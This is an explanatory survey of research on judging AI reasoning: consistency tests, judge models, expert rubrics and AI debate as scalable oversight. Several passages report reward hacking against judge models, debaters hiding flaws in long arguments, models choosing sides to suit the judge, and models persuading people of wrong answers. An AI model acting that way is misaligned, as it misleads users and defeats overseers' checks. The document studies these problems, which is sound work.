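By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. At least 782 critiques, more than half, still had only one rating.

The scoring has also changed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, a model's LMCA score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher scores are better, whereas the 2025 results used ranking error, for which lower was better, and results on one measure can't be converted to the other. A model whose ratings were all 0.2 above the experts' averages would still score 100, because a correlation depends only on whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

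The team estimates that even a model with the best possible judgment would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain some noise. If the raters' errors are independent, two raters' scores would correlate at about 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. Two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.55, even though each score was an average over several reviewers. Rating one objection with a detailed guide seems to produce more agreement than grading a paper. But LMCA also contains many plainly bad critiques, and raters agree more easily when some items are much worse than others.

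### Whether a model's answers fit together

LMCA is only as reliable as its experts. A second test by the same team, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), measures whether a model's separate answers could all be true together, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

The simplest example uses two claims, A and B. The probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability that A is true:

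P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose A is "people owe as much to strangers abroad as to their own neighbours", and B is "rich people ought to give away much of their income". A chatbot puts the probability of A at 40%. In a new chat, where it can't see that answer, it puts the probability of "A and B" at 55%. Claim A can be true either with B or without it, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

0.40 = 0.55 + P(A and not B)

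and the probability of A without B would have to be −15%, which is impossible. People make this mistake as well, because a claim that comes with a natural companion can sound more convincing than the same claim on its own.

The violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The right probability of A might be 60%, or that of "A and B" might be 30%. Whatever the right figures are, the errors in the two answers must add up to at least 15 percentage points. A user who had planned to rely on either number now has a reason not to, even if they have no view about what people owe to strangers.

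Passing a consistency test proves much less than failing one. Suppose one chatbot gives A a probability of 60% and "A and B" 40%, while another gives them 5% and 2%. Both are consistent, but they disagree so widely that at least one must be badly wrong. A committed utilitarian and a committed opponent of utilitarianism could both pass every such test, and so could someone with an elaborate theory that is coherent but false. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that nobody should trust the model's reasoning on those questions by default.

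ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 tests of 18 types, and each asks for either probabilities or an order of preference. Models wrote the tests, and an automatic procedure filtered them. The researchers have checked and approved 567, and only these count towards a model's published score. Human checks matter because a faulty test would penalise a model for sensible answers. For example, if "B" changed its meaning slightly between two questions, the answers wouldn't have to be consistent.

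### Trying it on a chatbot

A user can run a small version of this test in a few minutes. For the printing-press outline, it could start with two statements that can't both be true and can't both be false:

| Statement, each in a new chat | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Without the printing press, there would have been no Reformation | 55% |
| Even without the printing press, there would have been a Reformation | 70% |

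The answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 125%. The chatbot seems to lean towards whichever statement it has just read, which would also cast doubt on an outline it wrote in response to a leading request.

The chats need to be separate, with any memory feature turned off. In a single conversation, the chatbot can subtract its first answer of 55% from 100% and give 45%, even if it would have given a different number in a separate chat. Asking each question several times and comparing the averages also helps, because answers vary between attempts and a gap of two or three points may be chance. The questions need careful wording, because the chatbot could interpret an ambiguous word such as "caused" differently in each chat, and both answers could then be reasonable even if they seem inconsistent.

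The same idea works for arguments. The outline's third point moves from a pattern among towns to a cause. A user could ask for a score out of ten for that step alone, then ask in a new chat about the same step with goldsmiths in place of printers. If the chatbot gives the printers 8 and the goldsmiths 2, the gap reflects either a relevant difference between the two trades or the familiarity of the conclusion about printers. A relevant difference could be that presses, unlike goldsmiths, could spread Luther's ideas. The step didn't mention that, so it belongs in the outline.

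Consistent scores for printers and goldsmiths would be less informative, because a chatbot that gave both an 8 would be applying the same bad standard twice. These tests also don't detect what an outline leaves out. A chatbot that had never come across the local lords' role in the Reformation could still give consistent answers about printing.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA and ACCoRD with a third test, DTBench, in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. DTBench covers situations in which one agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do, as when a program plays a game against a copy of itself. According to Epoch AI, 407 of DTBench's multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, and guessing would get 40% of them right. Another 130 questions about which decision theory a model favours don't count towards the score.

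LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench 20% each. A score of 0 is what random guessing would get. The estimated ceiling is below 100 because of the noise in the LMCA ratings:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1). Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. The best models were well below the ceiling on LMCA and ACCoRD, but Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. The team loosely expects LMCA to start to saturate in about a year, when the best models would agree with the experts about as closely as the noise allows.

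A single index score can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model scores 70 on LMCA, 62 on ACCoRD and 96 on DTBench, and another scores 60, 92 and 96. Both get an index score of 73.6, but the first is much better at judging critiques and the second at keeping its answers consistent. The LMCA score, which Epoch AI publishes separately, is the most relevant for someone who wants a model to assess an objection to an outline. But it measures agreement with a small group of philosophically minded researchers, who rated few critiques on topics like the Reformation.

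## AI models as judges of arguments and expert work

Researchers can also use the experts' ratings in LMCA to train a judge model, a language model that scores or compares texts. A judge model that rated arguments as specialists do would give a non-expert something close to a specialist's opinion within seconds. Researchers have tested judge models on philosophical critiques, legal and financial advice, research reports and student essays. None of these has a ground truth for quality, so researchers mostly measure success by how closely the model's judgments match people's.

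### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes how the LMCA researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. The experts scored the critiques but explained few of their scores, so the researchers couldn't easily teach the model to reason like an expert. Instead, they prompted it to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9.

Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 6 a probability of 40% and 7 a probability of 60%, for example, the rating is 6.6. This method produces the same rating every time, whereas a model that reasons in words first can give a different one on each attempt. Skipping the reasoning raised the untrained model's ranking error only slightly,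 from 0.100 to 0.108.

The simplest way to train such a judge would be to reward it when its average matches the expert's rating. But very different probabilities can have the same average, as in this invented example of a critique that an expert has rated 4:

| Model's probabilities | Average |
|---|---|
| 50% on 0 and 50% on 8 | 4 |
| 25% on 3, 50% on 4 and 25% on 5 | 4 |

Both averages match the expert's rating, but the top row splits the probability between the critique being worthless and being excellent. The researchers therefore trained the model to match a bell-shaped spread of probabilities centred on the expert's rating. The bottom row nearly matches that spread, while the top row is far from it. The spread also allows for the expert's uncertainty. An expert who gave a 4 might have given a 5 on another day, so the model's penalty should be much smaller for predicting a 5 than a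 9.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. In all five, training made Qwen better at ranking critiques it hadn't seen. Training closed about half the gap between the untrained Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, which was still the better judge.

Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. Untrained Qwen had overrated many worthless critiques, especially those written by models. After training, it scored none of the worthless critiques in the same test set at 0.9 or above. A model that had only learned to score more harshly would also avoid those high scores, but its ranking of the critiques wouldn't have improved.

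The model might also have learned to give lower ratings to prose that sounds AI-written. To test this, the researchers had it rate reworded versions of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it can't have been relying only on particular phrases from the training set. The researchers acknowledge that it could still use superficial cues that survive rewording, perhaps including a confident tone.

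Rewording hardly changed the untrained model's scores either, even though the model had rated many worthless critiques highly. A judge can therefore give consistent scores that are wrong.

The results were less clear when the critiques were translated into Mandarin. On two of the five data splits, the trained model judged the translated critiques less accurately than the untrained model did. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early. When they trained for four times as long on one split, the error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin. However, the original training had already helped with Mandarin on that split, so this doesn't show that longer training would help on the two splits where Mandarin results got worse.

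Emery Cooper rated nearly all of LMCA, so the model has probably learned any blind spots she has. Testing it against more of her ratings wouldn't reveal them.

The researchers hope to use judges like this to train models to write better arguments, but they expect reward hacking to be a major problem. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In the study by Wen and colleagues, models trained on approval became better at getting human readers to accept wrong answers. A writer model trained on a judge's scores could similarly learn to raise those scores without writing better arguments.

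A chatbot user causes a small version of this problem by asking for rewrites of an outline until a judge model gives it a 9.

### Turning one hard question into many easier ones

Judge models may be more reliable when each question they answer is narrow. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 realistic questions, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met by a response. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults.

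One of the legal questions is about a man in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer searching his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in his own driveway, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer wants to know the best way to defend him before trial.

Only someone who knew the law could say whether a response to this prompt was good advice. But one criterion, worth 10 points, only requires the response to cite Glik v. Cunniffe, a 2011 federal appeals court decision about filming the police, as the prevailing law. Anyone can search a response for that name. The expert who wrote the criterion had already done the difficult part by identifying the case and deciding how much it matters.

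A response can meet this criterion without explaining the case correctly or connecting it to what happened in the driveway. Other criteria cover some of this. One gives credit for arguing that officers doing their public duties in a public place have no reasonable expectation of privacy. But at least two more give credit for almost the same point, although the instructions ruled out repetition, so a response could earn points three times for one argument. No criterion covers whether the arguments fit together or come in a useful order.

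To calculate the score, Akyürek and colleagues add up the weights of all the criteria that the response meets, then divide by the sum of the positive weights. A historian's rubric for the printing-press outline might include these three criteria, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Met by the outline? |
|---|---|---|
| Places the press before Luther's protest | +3 | Yes |
| Explains why some towns had presses and others didn't | +10 | No |
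| Treats printing as the cause of the whole Reformation | −8 | Yes |

The outline's score would be

(3 − 8) / (3 + 10) = −0.38

A non-expert with this rubric could find the outline's main weakness in a minute, but probably couldn't have written the rubric. A chatbot could write one, but the user would be relying on it to choose the right criteria. The rubric also doesn't mention the local lords, so an outline that left them out would lose no points.

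Even a specific criterion can have more than one fair reading. Suppose the chatbot adds that "printers settled where business was good". One judge might count this as explaining why some towns had presses, while another might want evidence. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that a judge model tends to adopt one reading in such cases, and the user never learns that there was a choice. They describe a content-moderation system that gives the model several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person if the verdicts conflict.

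Akyürek and colleagues tested three judge models on 101 of the tasks. The models and two experts each decided which criteria the responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met.

| Judge | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |

Two of the three models agreed with an expert about as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. None was among the strongest models of its time, so current models might do at least as well.

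These kappas measure only how far raters agreed on whether a response met each criterion. The raters in the sunscreen study, who also checked texts for particular points, reached 0.92, so a kappa near 0.6 shows that the professionals' criteria left considerable room for interpretation. In a separate check, other experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate and relevant. Neither the kappas nor this percentage measures how often two experts would agree on which of two responses gave the better advice.

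### Standards that experts can't write down

A rubric can capture only the part of an expert's judgment that the expert can put into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

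One method adjusted the model using a few of an expert's scores and a description of the expert's professional background. When the method also used the expert's own account of how they assigned scores, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, and rose for only one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on experience they can't easily express as rules. They also point out that they collected the written criteria after the experts had scored the proposals, so some experts may have described standards they hadn't used. In either case, a model could apply a rubric of these criteria perfectly and still disagree with the expert about which proposal is better.

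The adjusted model matched the expert's score exactly 36% of the time on average for technical validity, but only 4% for innovativeness. A reader can often assess technical validity from the proposal itself, whereas judging innovativeness requires knowing what already exists. A judge model may have similar difficulty assessing the originality or emphasis of an outline on the Reformation.

The experts were also inconsistent. When Lin and colleagues asked them to rescore some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the others moved by one point. The exact share is unreliable because the published percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores. The model was small and old, and a stronger one would probably do better, but the experts' inconsistency limits how closely any model can match their scores.

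### More agreement than the experts have among themselves

A judge model can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, as Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found in a test in *The Alien Space of Science*. Their system proposes research ideas that make sense but that few researchers would be likely to think of. They took 40 ideas from their system and rival methods, and had an automated system run small experiments and write a report on each. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs.

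To check GPT-5.5's verdicts, the team recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also chose the same report as the majority of experts in eight of the ten pairs.

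Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these experts agreed only slightly more often than chance. With ten pairs, the margin of error for GPT-5.5's figure runs from 54% to 80%, which means its lead over the experts could be luck.

Even a real lead wouldn't show that the judge was right. Suppose that each expert, deciding independently, picks the longer of two reports 70% of the time. The probability that two experts agree is then

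0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58%. A judge that always picks the longer report would agree with each expert 70% of the time. These figures are very close to the real ones, yet this judge considers nothing but length. If the longer report were the worse one in every pair, the judge would always be wrong.

Suppose instead that each expert picks the better report 70% of the time, and the judge always picks the better one. Experts would again agree with each other 58% of the time and with the judge 70% of the time. In both cases, the judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other because it applies one preference consistently, while each expert sometimes departs from it. We can't tell from the agreement figures whether that preference is for quality or length.

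This matters for Artiles and colleagues' conclusions. When ten people with postgraduate degrees rated the ideas, those from the new system and from Claude tied for overall quality. When GPT-5.5 judged which ideas were both plausible and original, the new system won 55.6% of its comparisons and Claude 48.9%. After the team kept only the top half of each method's ideas, the figures were 72.2% and 27.8%. These criteria differ, so both the human and GPT-5.5 results could be correct. But the check against 50 experts covered only the reports, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a good judge of an idea's originality.

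### A teacher who was stricter about logic

*Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues, 2026), a small Swedish study, tested judge models on arguments more directly. Master's students asked a chatbot to argue for one of four theses, such as that humans have an innate capacity for language. They then had to write a counterargument of at least 300 words without using AI. Two fellow students, an experienced teacher and six models scored each of the 35 counterarguments from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including logic and correctness.

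The teacher seemed to score logic more strictly than the average student or the models did, according to Luleå University of Technology, where the study took place. If the teacher was right, the models missed weaknesses in reasoning, which non-experts most need a judge to find.

The teacher may also just have been a strict marker. The study had only one teacher, who was also an author. The authors all belong to a machine-learning group, while two of the theses were about population genetics and teaching methods, so the teacher was an expert at marking student work but not necessarily in every thesis topic.

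Adewumi and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Five of the models scored 0.33 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.17, all lower than the students' values. They conclude that the models' assessments generally align with people's, which seems to overstate the agreement that a value of 0.33 represents.

Five models got the same result, but three of them were versions of ChatGPT, and all five may have missed the same faults.

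### Why five models are not five opinions

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models that agree with each other also agree with people. Three people scored each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, as did five models from different companies. The researchers calculated the average correlation between two models, between two people, and between a model and a person.

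| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer makes things up | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer meets checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the models' agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level that people reached with each other. On the checkable requirements, it was 88%. The models agreed with each other on the subjective criteria about as much as the people did, so agreement among models does not show that they can replace people.

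Averaging several models' scores helps, but only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues compared averages of up to five models with the average of two people's scores, and used the third person as a benchmark. They report the results as angles, which correspond roughly to these correlations:

| Criterion | One model | Five models | Unlimited models (estimate) | The third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
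| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Making things up | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Checkable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

On the checkable requirements, five models together predicted two human raters' scores better than the third rater did. On the subjective criteria, even an unlimited number of similar models would predict those scores less well than one person, but the gap is small enough that five models might be an acceptable substitute for one extra rater. Five extra people would presumably do better.

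This study is limited as evidence about arguments because the texts were answers to everyday questions, the models included the obsolete GPT-4, and only one criterion was checkable. In Telugu, one of the eight languages, the models agreed with people almost as much as with each other.

Averaging stops helping because it cancels only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose that *n* models are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

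*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. If *r* is 0.5, five models are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent judges. However many more the user adds, they will never be worth more than two.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for outlines about the Reformation. It is probably well above zero, because developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways. Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In a second dataset, on health advice, Mukherjee and colleagues found that each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different companies.

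Models can also agree because they all read an ambiguous word the same way. If five models accept that printing "caused" the Reformation, they may all have taken "caused" to mean "helped bring about". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that such agreement can be more troubling than disagreement, because it hides the ambiguity.

### When a verdict is worth using

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for people who use judge models, including what the criteria miss and whether anyone has tested the judge on difficult cases. A chatbot user can think about what the criteria miss but will rarely know of a relevant test. A judge that works well on legal advice may not work well on history.

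The evidence for AI judges is most favourable when someone who knows the subject has written the criteria and the judge only has to decide whether a text meets them. A non-expert with the historian's rubric could ask a model whether the outline explains why some towns had presses, and have it quote the sentence that does. They could then read that sentence themselves instead of having to trust the verdict.

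A judge model may also be useful for sorting many texts. Someone with 30 outlines could use one to decide which to read first, since a few mistakes would do little harm. The trained version of Qwen improved most at recognising bad critiques, the skill that sorting requires. But untrained Qwen gave high scores to many worthless critiques, so a high score from an ordinary chatbot is not enough reason to accept an outline without reading it.

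A single overall score is weakest as evidence when the question depends on emphasis, originality or what experts would find convincing. If a judge model gives the printing-press outline 8 out of 10, a non-expert can't tell whether the score reflects the evidence about towns or the confident prose. Two more models that also gave it an 8 would add little. A historian who gave it a 4 and asked why some towns had presses would be more useful than all three models, because the non-expert could reread the outline with that question in mind.

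## Two models arguing before a judge who knows less

A historian's objection helps a non-expert know what to look for in the text. Debate is an attempt to get similar objections from a model. Two models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Only one can win, so each can improve its chances by exposing the other's mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss.

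Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't check by themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### How a debate narrows a question

One example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One model, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali is ahead again. The debate ends when one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

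The judge only has to assess a fact about passports, not compare every destination in the world. But a judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beat her first answer. This rule keeps the debate short by limiting both models to one line of disagreement.

The same method can settle claims that are too big for the judge to check. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range and says which of her two figures is wrong. They repeat the process on that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

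### A story the judges couldn't read

The best-known test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because its models are obsolete. It used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters, usually two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, had read the story, but the judges hadn't. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

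For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, a set-up called consultancy. The adviser replied to questions and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Other judges had no help.

| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate brought the human judges close to the 89% accuracy that people who could read the stories had reached in earlier work. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy. The judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. Excluding verdicts held with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

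Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 32 versions of an argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, and the added skill helped the correct side more than the incorrect one. When a single adviser was more persuasive, model judges became less accurate.

This result depended on the quoted evidence. One debater always defended the correct answer, and both could quote the story. Software marked the quotations that were genuine. When the researchers removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate. The judges were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both the quotations and the debaters' own words, so the debaters' arguments had on balance helped the wrong side. The researchers warn that without checked evidence, a debater could invent another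 version of the story.

### When nobody hides the evidence

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of question, including mathematics and logic, with models as the judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. It also beat the judge's unaided answers when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters were more capable than the judge but had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

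Kenton and colleagues admit that the single adviser is easy to beat because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. A chatbot usually argues for the answer it rates as right, so they also let the adviser choose its side. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a right one.

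*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-adviser situation. The consultants who asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation were in the same situation.

### People judging contested claims

Two later experiments tested people on questions many already had opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers, and the models could cite reference sources.

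In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool for checking quotations. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

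| Study | Before → after debate | Before → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, the single adviser did the most harm when it argued against judges who had started with the correct answer, only 49.3% of whom kept it. Debate had an advantage of 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance.

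The newer result is weaker than it looks. The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but the 57.6% it reached appears to be 53 correct answers from 92 people, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Before reading anything, the debate group also scored about ten points lower than the single-adviser group, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean.

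Small groups did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. A group of people discussed the debate with each other, but the discussion added nothing. Someone with a few friends to ask could show them both cases and collect their verdicts before they discuss them.

Handing the debate to a third model is riskier. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

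Stronger debaters may make the judge's job even harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and others that compared debate with three other ways of supervising a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, but every method did worse as the gap grew.

### What a debate about an outline would end on

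All these questions had correct answers, even if the judges didn't know them. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Questions about an outline may have no correct answer at all.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate whether the printing-press outline is well built. Bob objects that it never explains why some towns had presses and others didn't. The judge can confirm this by reading the outline, so the debate has already helped. Bob then objects that the outline ignores local lords. Alice replies that lords mattered less than printing, Bob says they mattered more, and both can quote historians accurately. The debate has narrowed to one point, as it should, but settling it requires weighing the two causes, and the judge needed the debate because they couldn't do that themselves.

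Depth is a harder case. If Bob says that a thesis about moral duties misses an important distinction, he can quote the sentence where it should appear. The quotation proves that the distinction is absent, but whether the thesis needs it is a conceptual question. The judge can still learn something from the exchange, but without a ground truth researchers can't count how often debate leads judges to the right verdict.

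In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first recorded which side each model chose when asked directly. Models won more often when they argued for the side they had chosen, but GPT-5 rated their arguments for the opposite side as better, especially in clarity and relevance. Without correct answers to compare against, the researchers could not check whether the wins or the ratings were the better guide.

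The choice of sides can also rule out the best answer. Khan and colleagues always assigned one debater the correct answer to defend. But a user who sets "printing caused the Reformation" against "printing made no difference" may have given both models a false claim to defend, when the evidence best supports something in between.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In the example with prime numbers, Bob wins because he can always tell which half contains the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes described what happens when he can't, which is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that she and Paul Christiano had been running debates between people, mainly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

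Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step, and Alice may not know where it is either. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 99% chance of picking a sound one. Alice then defends it successfully, and the judge sees Bob lose the point.

The judge has no good rule for this situation. If Alice wins whenever Bob can't name the flaw, she can win with false conclusions by making her arguments long enough. If Bob wins whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, including a sound one.

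The printing-press outline is too short to hide an error this way. But a chatbot could expand it into a 40-page paper with a statistical model and dozens of decisions about which towns to count. An economist might be sure that the estimated effect was far too large without being able to say which decision had inflated it.

One reply is to let the judge remain undecided. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* asks judges for probabilities, so that they can report low confidence when a debate is confusing. In the worst case, they can accept a conclusion only when one side has proved it. This protects them from confident mistakes, but it also means they fail to accept some true conclusions.

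*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task. He no longer has to find the faulty step, and instead estimates how likely each step is to be true. If he gives every step 99% and treats the possible errors as independent, the probability that all 100 are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

or 37%. Alice can't defeat him by pointing to the faulty step's estimate, because she can't find that step either. However, the same small doubts would also reduce a completely sound argument to 37%. The method therefore suits arguments whose conclusions can survive small errors in the estimates, which a chain of 100 essential steps can't.

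Another proposal, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), has the models work together instead of competing. They reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a much weaker judge can check. This removes the reward for confusing the judge. It wouldn't help with a flaw that neither model can locate, since they would have no simpler point to give the judge.

### Persuading people of true and false answers

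Debate is supposed to give the truthful side an advantage. Experiments with a single persuader measure that advantage when nobody argues back. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered quiz questions while chatting with a partner who steered them towards either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding.

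| Partner | Accuracy when steered towards the right answer | Accuracy when steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. The truth did have an advantage, since most people resisted the model's false suggestions. But a person whose model partner was truthful half the time would average

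(82.4 + 55.1) / 2 = 68.8

or 68.8%, slightly worse than having no partner. They would also feel surer of their answers. Average confidence was 78.9% with the model and 66.5% alone.

People who don't know the subject may have even less protection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were as persuasive when arguing for false answers as for true ones if people had little confidence in their own answers. False arguments were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the correct answer. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

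Some persuasion has little to do with the merits of a case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still shifted people's agreement by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Both raised money for the same charity, so its merits can't explain the difference.

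Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and made it wait as long as a person would take to write them, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This fits the earlier finding about flooding people with facts. In a debate between two models, both can write equally fast, but a judge may still favor the longer case because of its length. Khan and colleagues found this bias in their model judges.

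### Asking a chatbot for both sides

A user can imitate a debate by opening two separate chats and asking each to make the strongest case for one side. None of these experiments tested that, but the opening round of Khan and colleagues' debates comes closest, because each model argued without seeing the other's case. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds, which suggests that two opposing cases can be useful even with little rebuttal. But those cases contained checked quotations from a story, and earlier one- and two-turn debates between people, on the same set of reading questions, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy.

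For the printing-press outline, the user could ask one chat to defend the outline as written and another to make the strongest case against it. The critic would then not have to claim that printing made no difference. A limit of 100 words each would keep either side from winning by writing more. The user could then paste each case into the other chat and ask for one reply to its most important point, with a source. Having both sides reply to the opening cases is fairer than giving one of them the last word, since Carro and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that judges favoured whichever model spoke second.

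The user shouldn't say which side they prefer. In the same experiment, models that could choose a side tended to pick the side that would suit the judge, even when they had taken the opposite side before. For the same reason, a user who says they wrote the outline may get gentler criticism.

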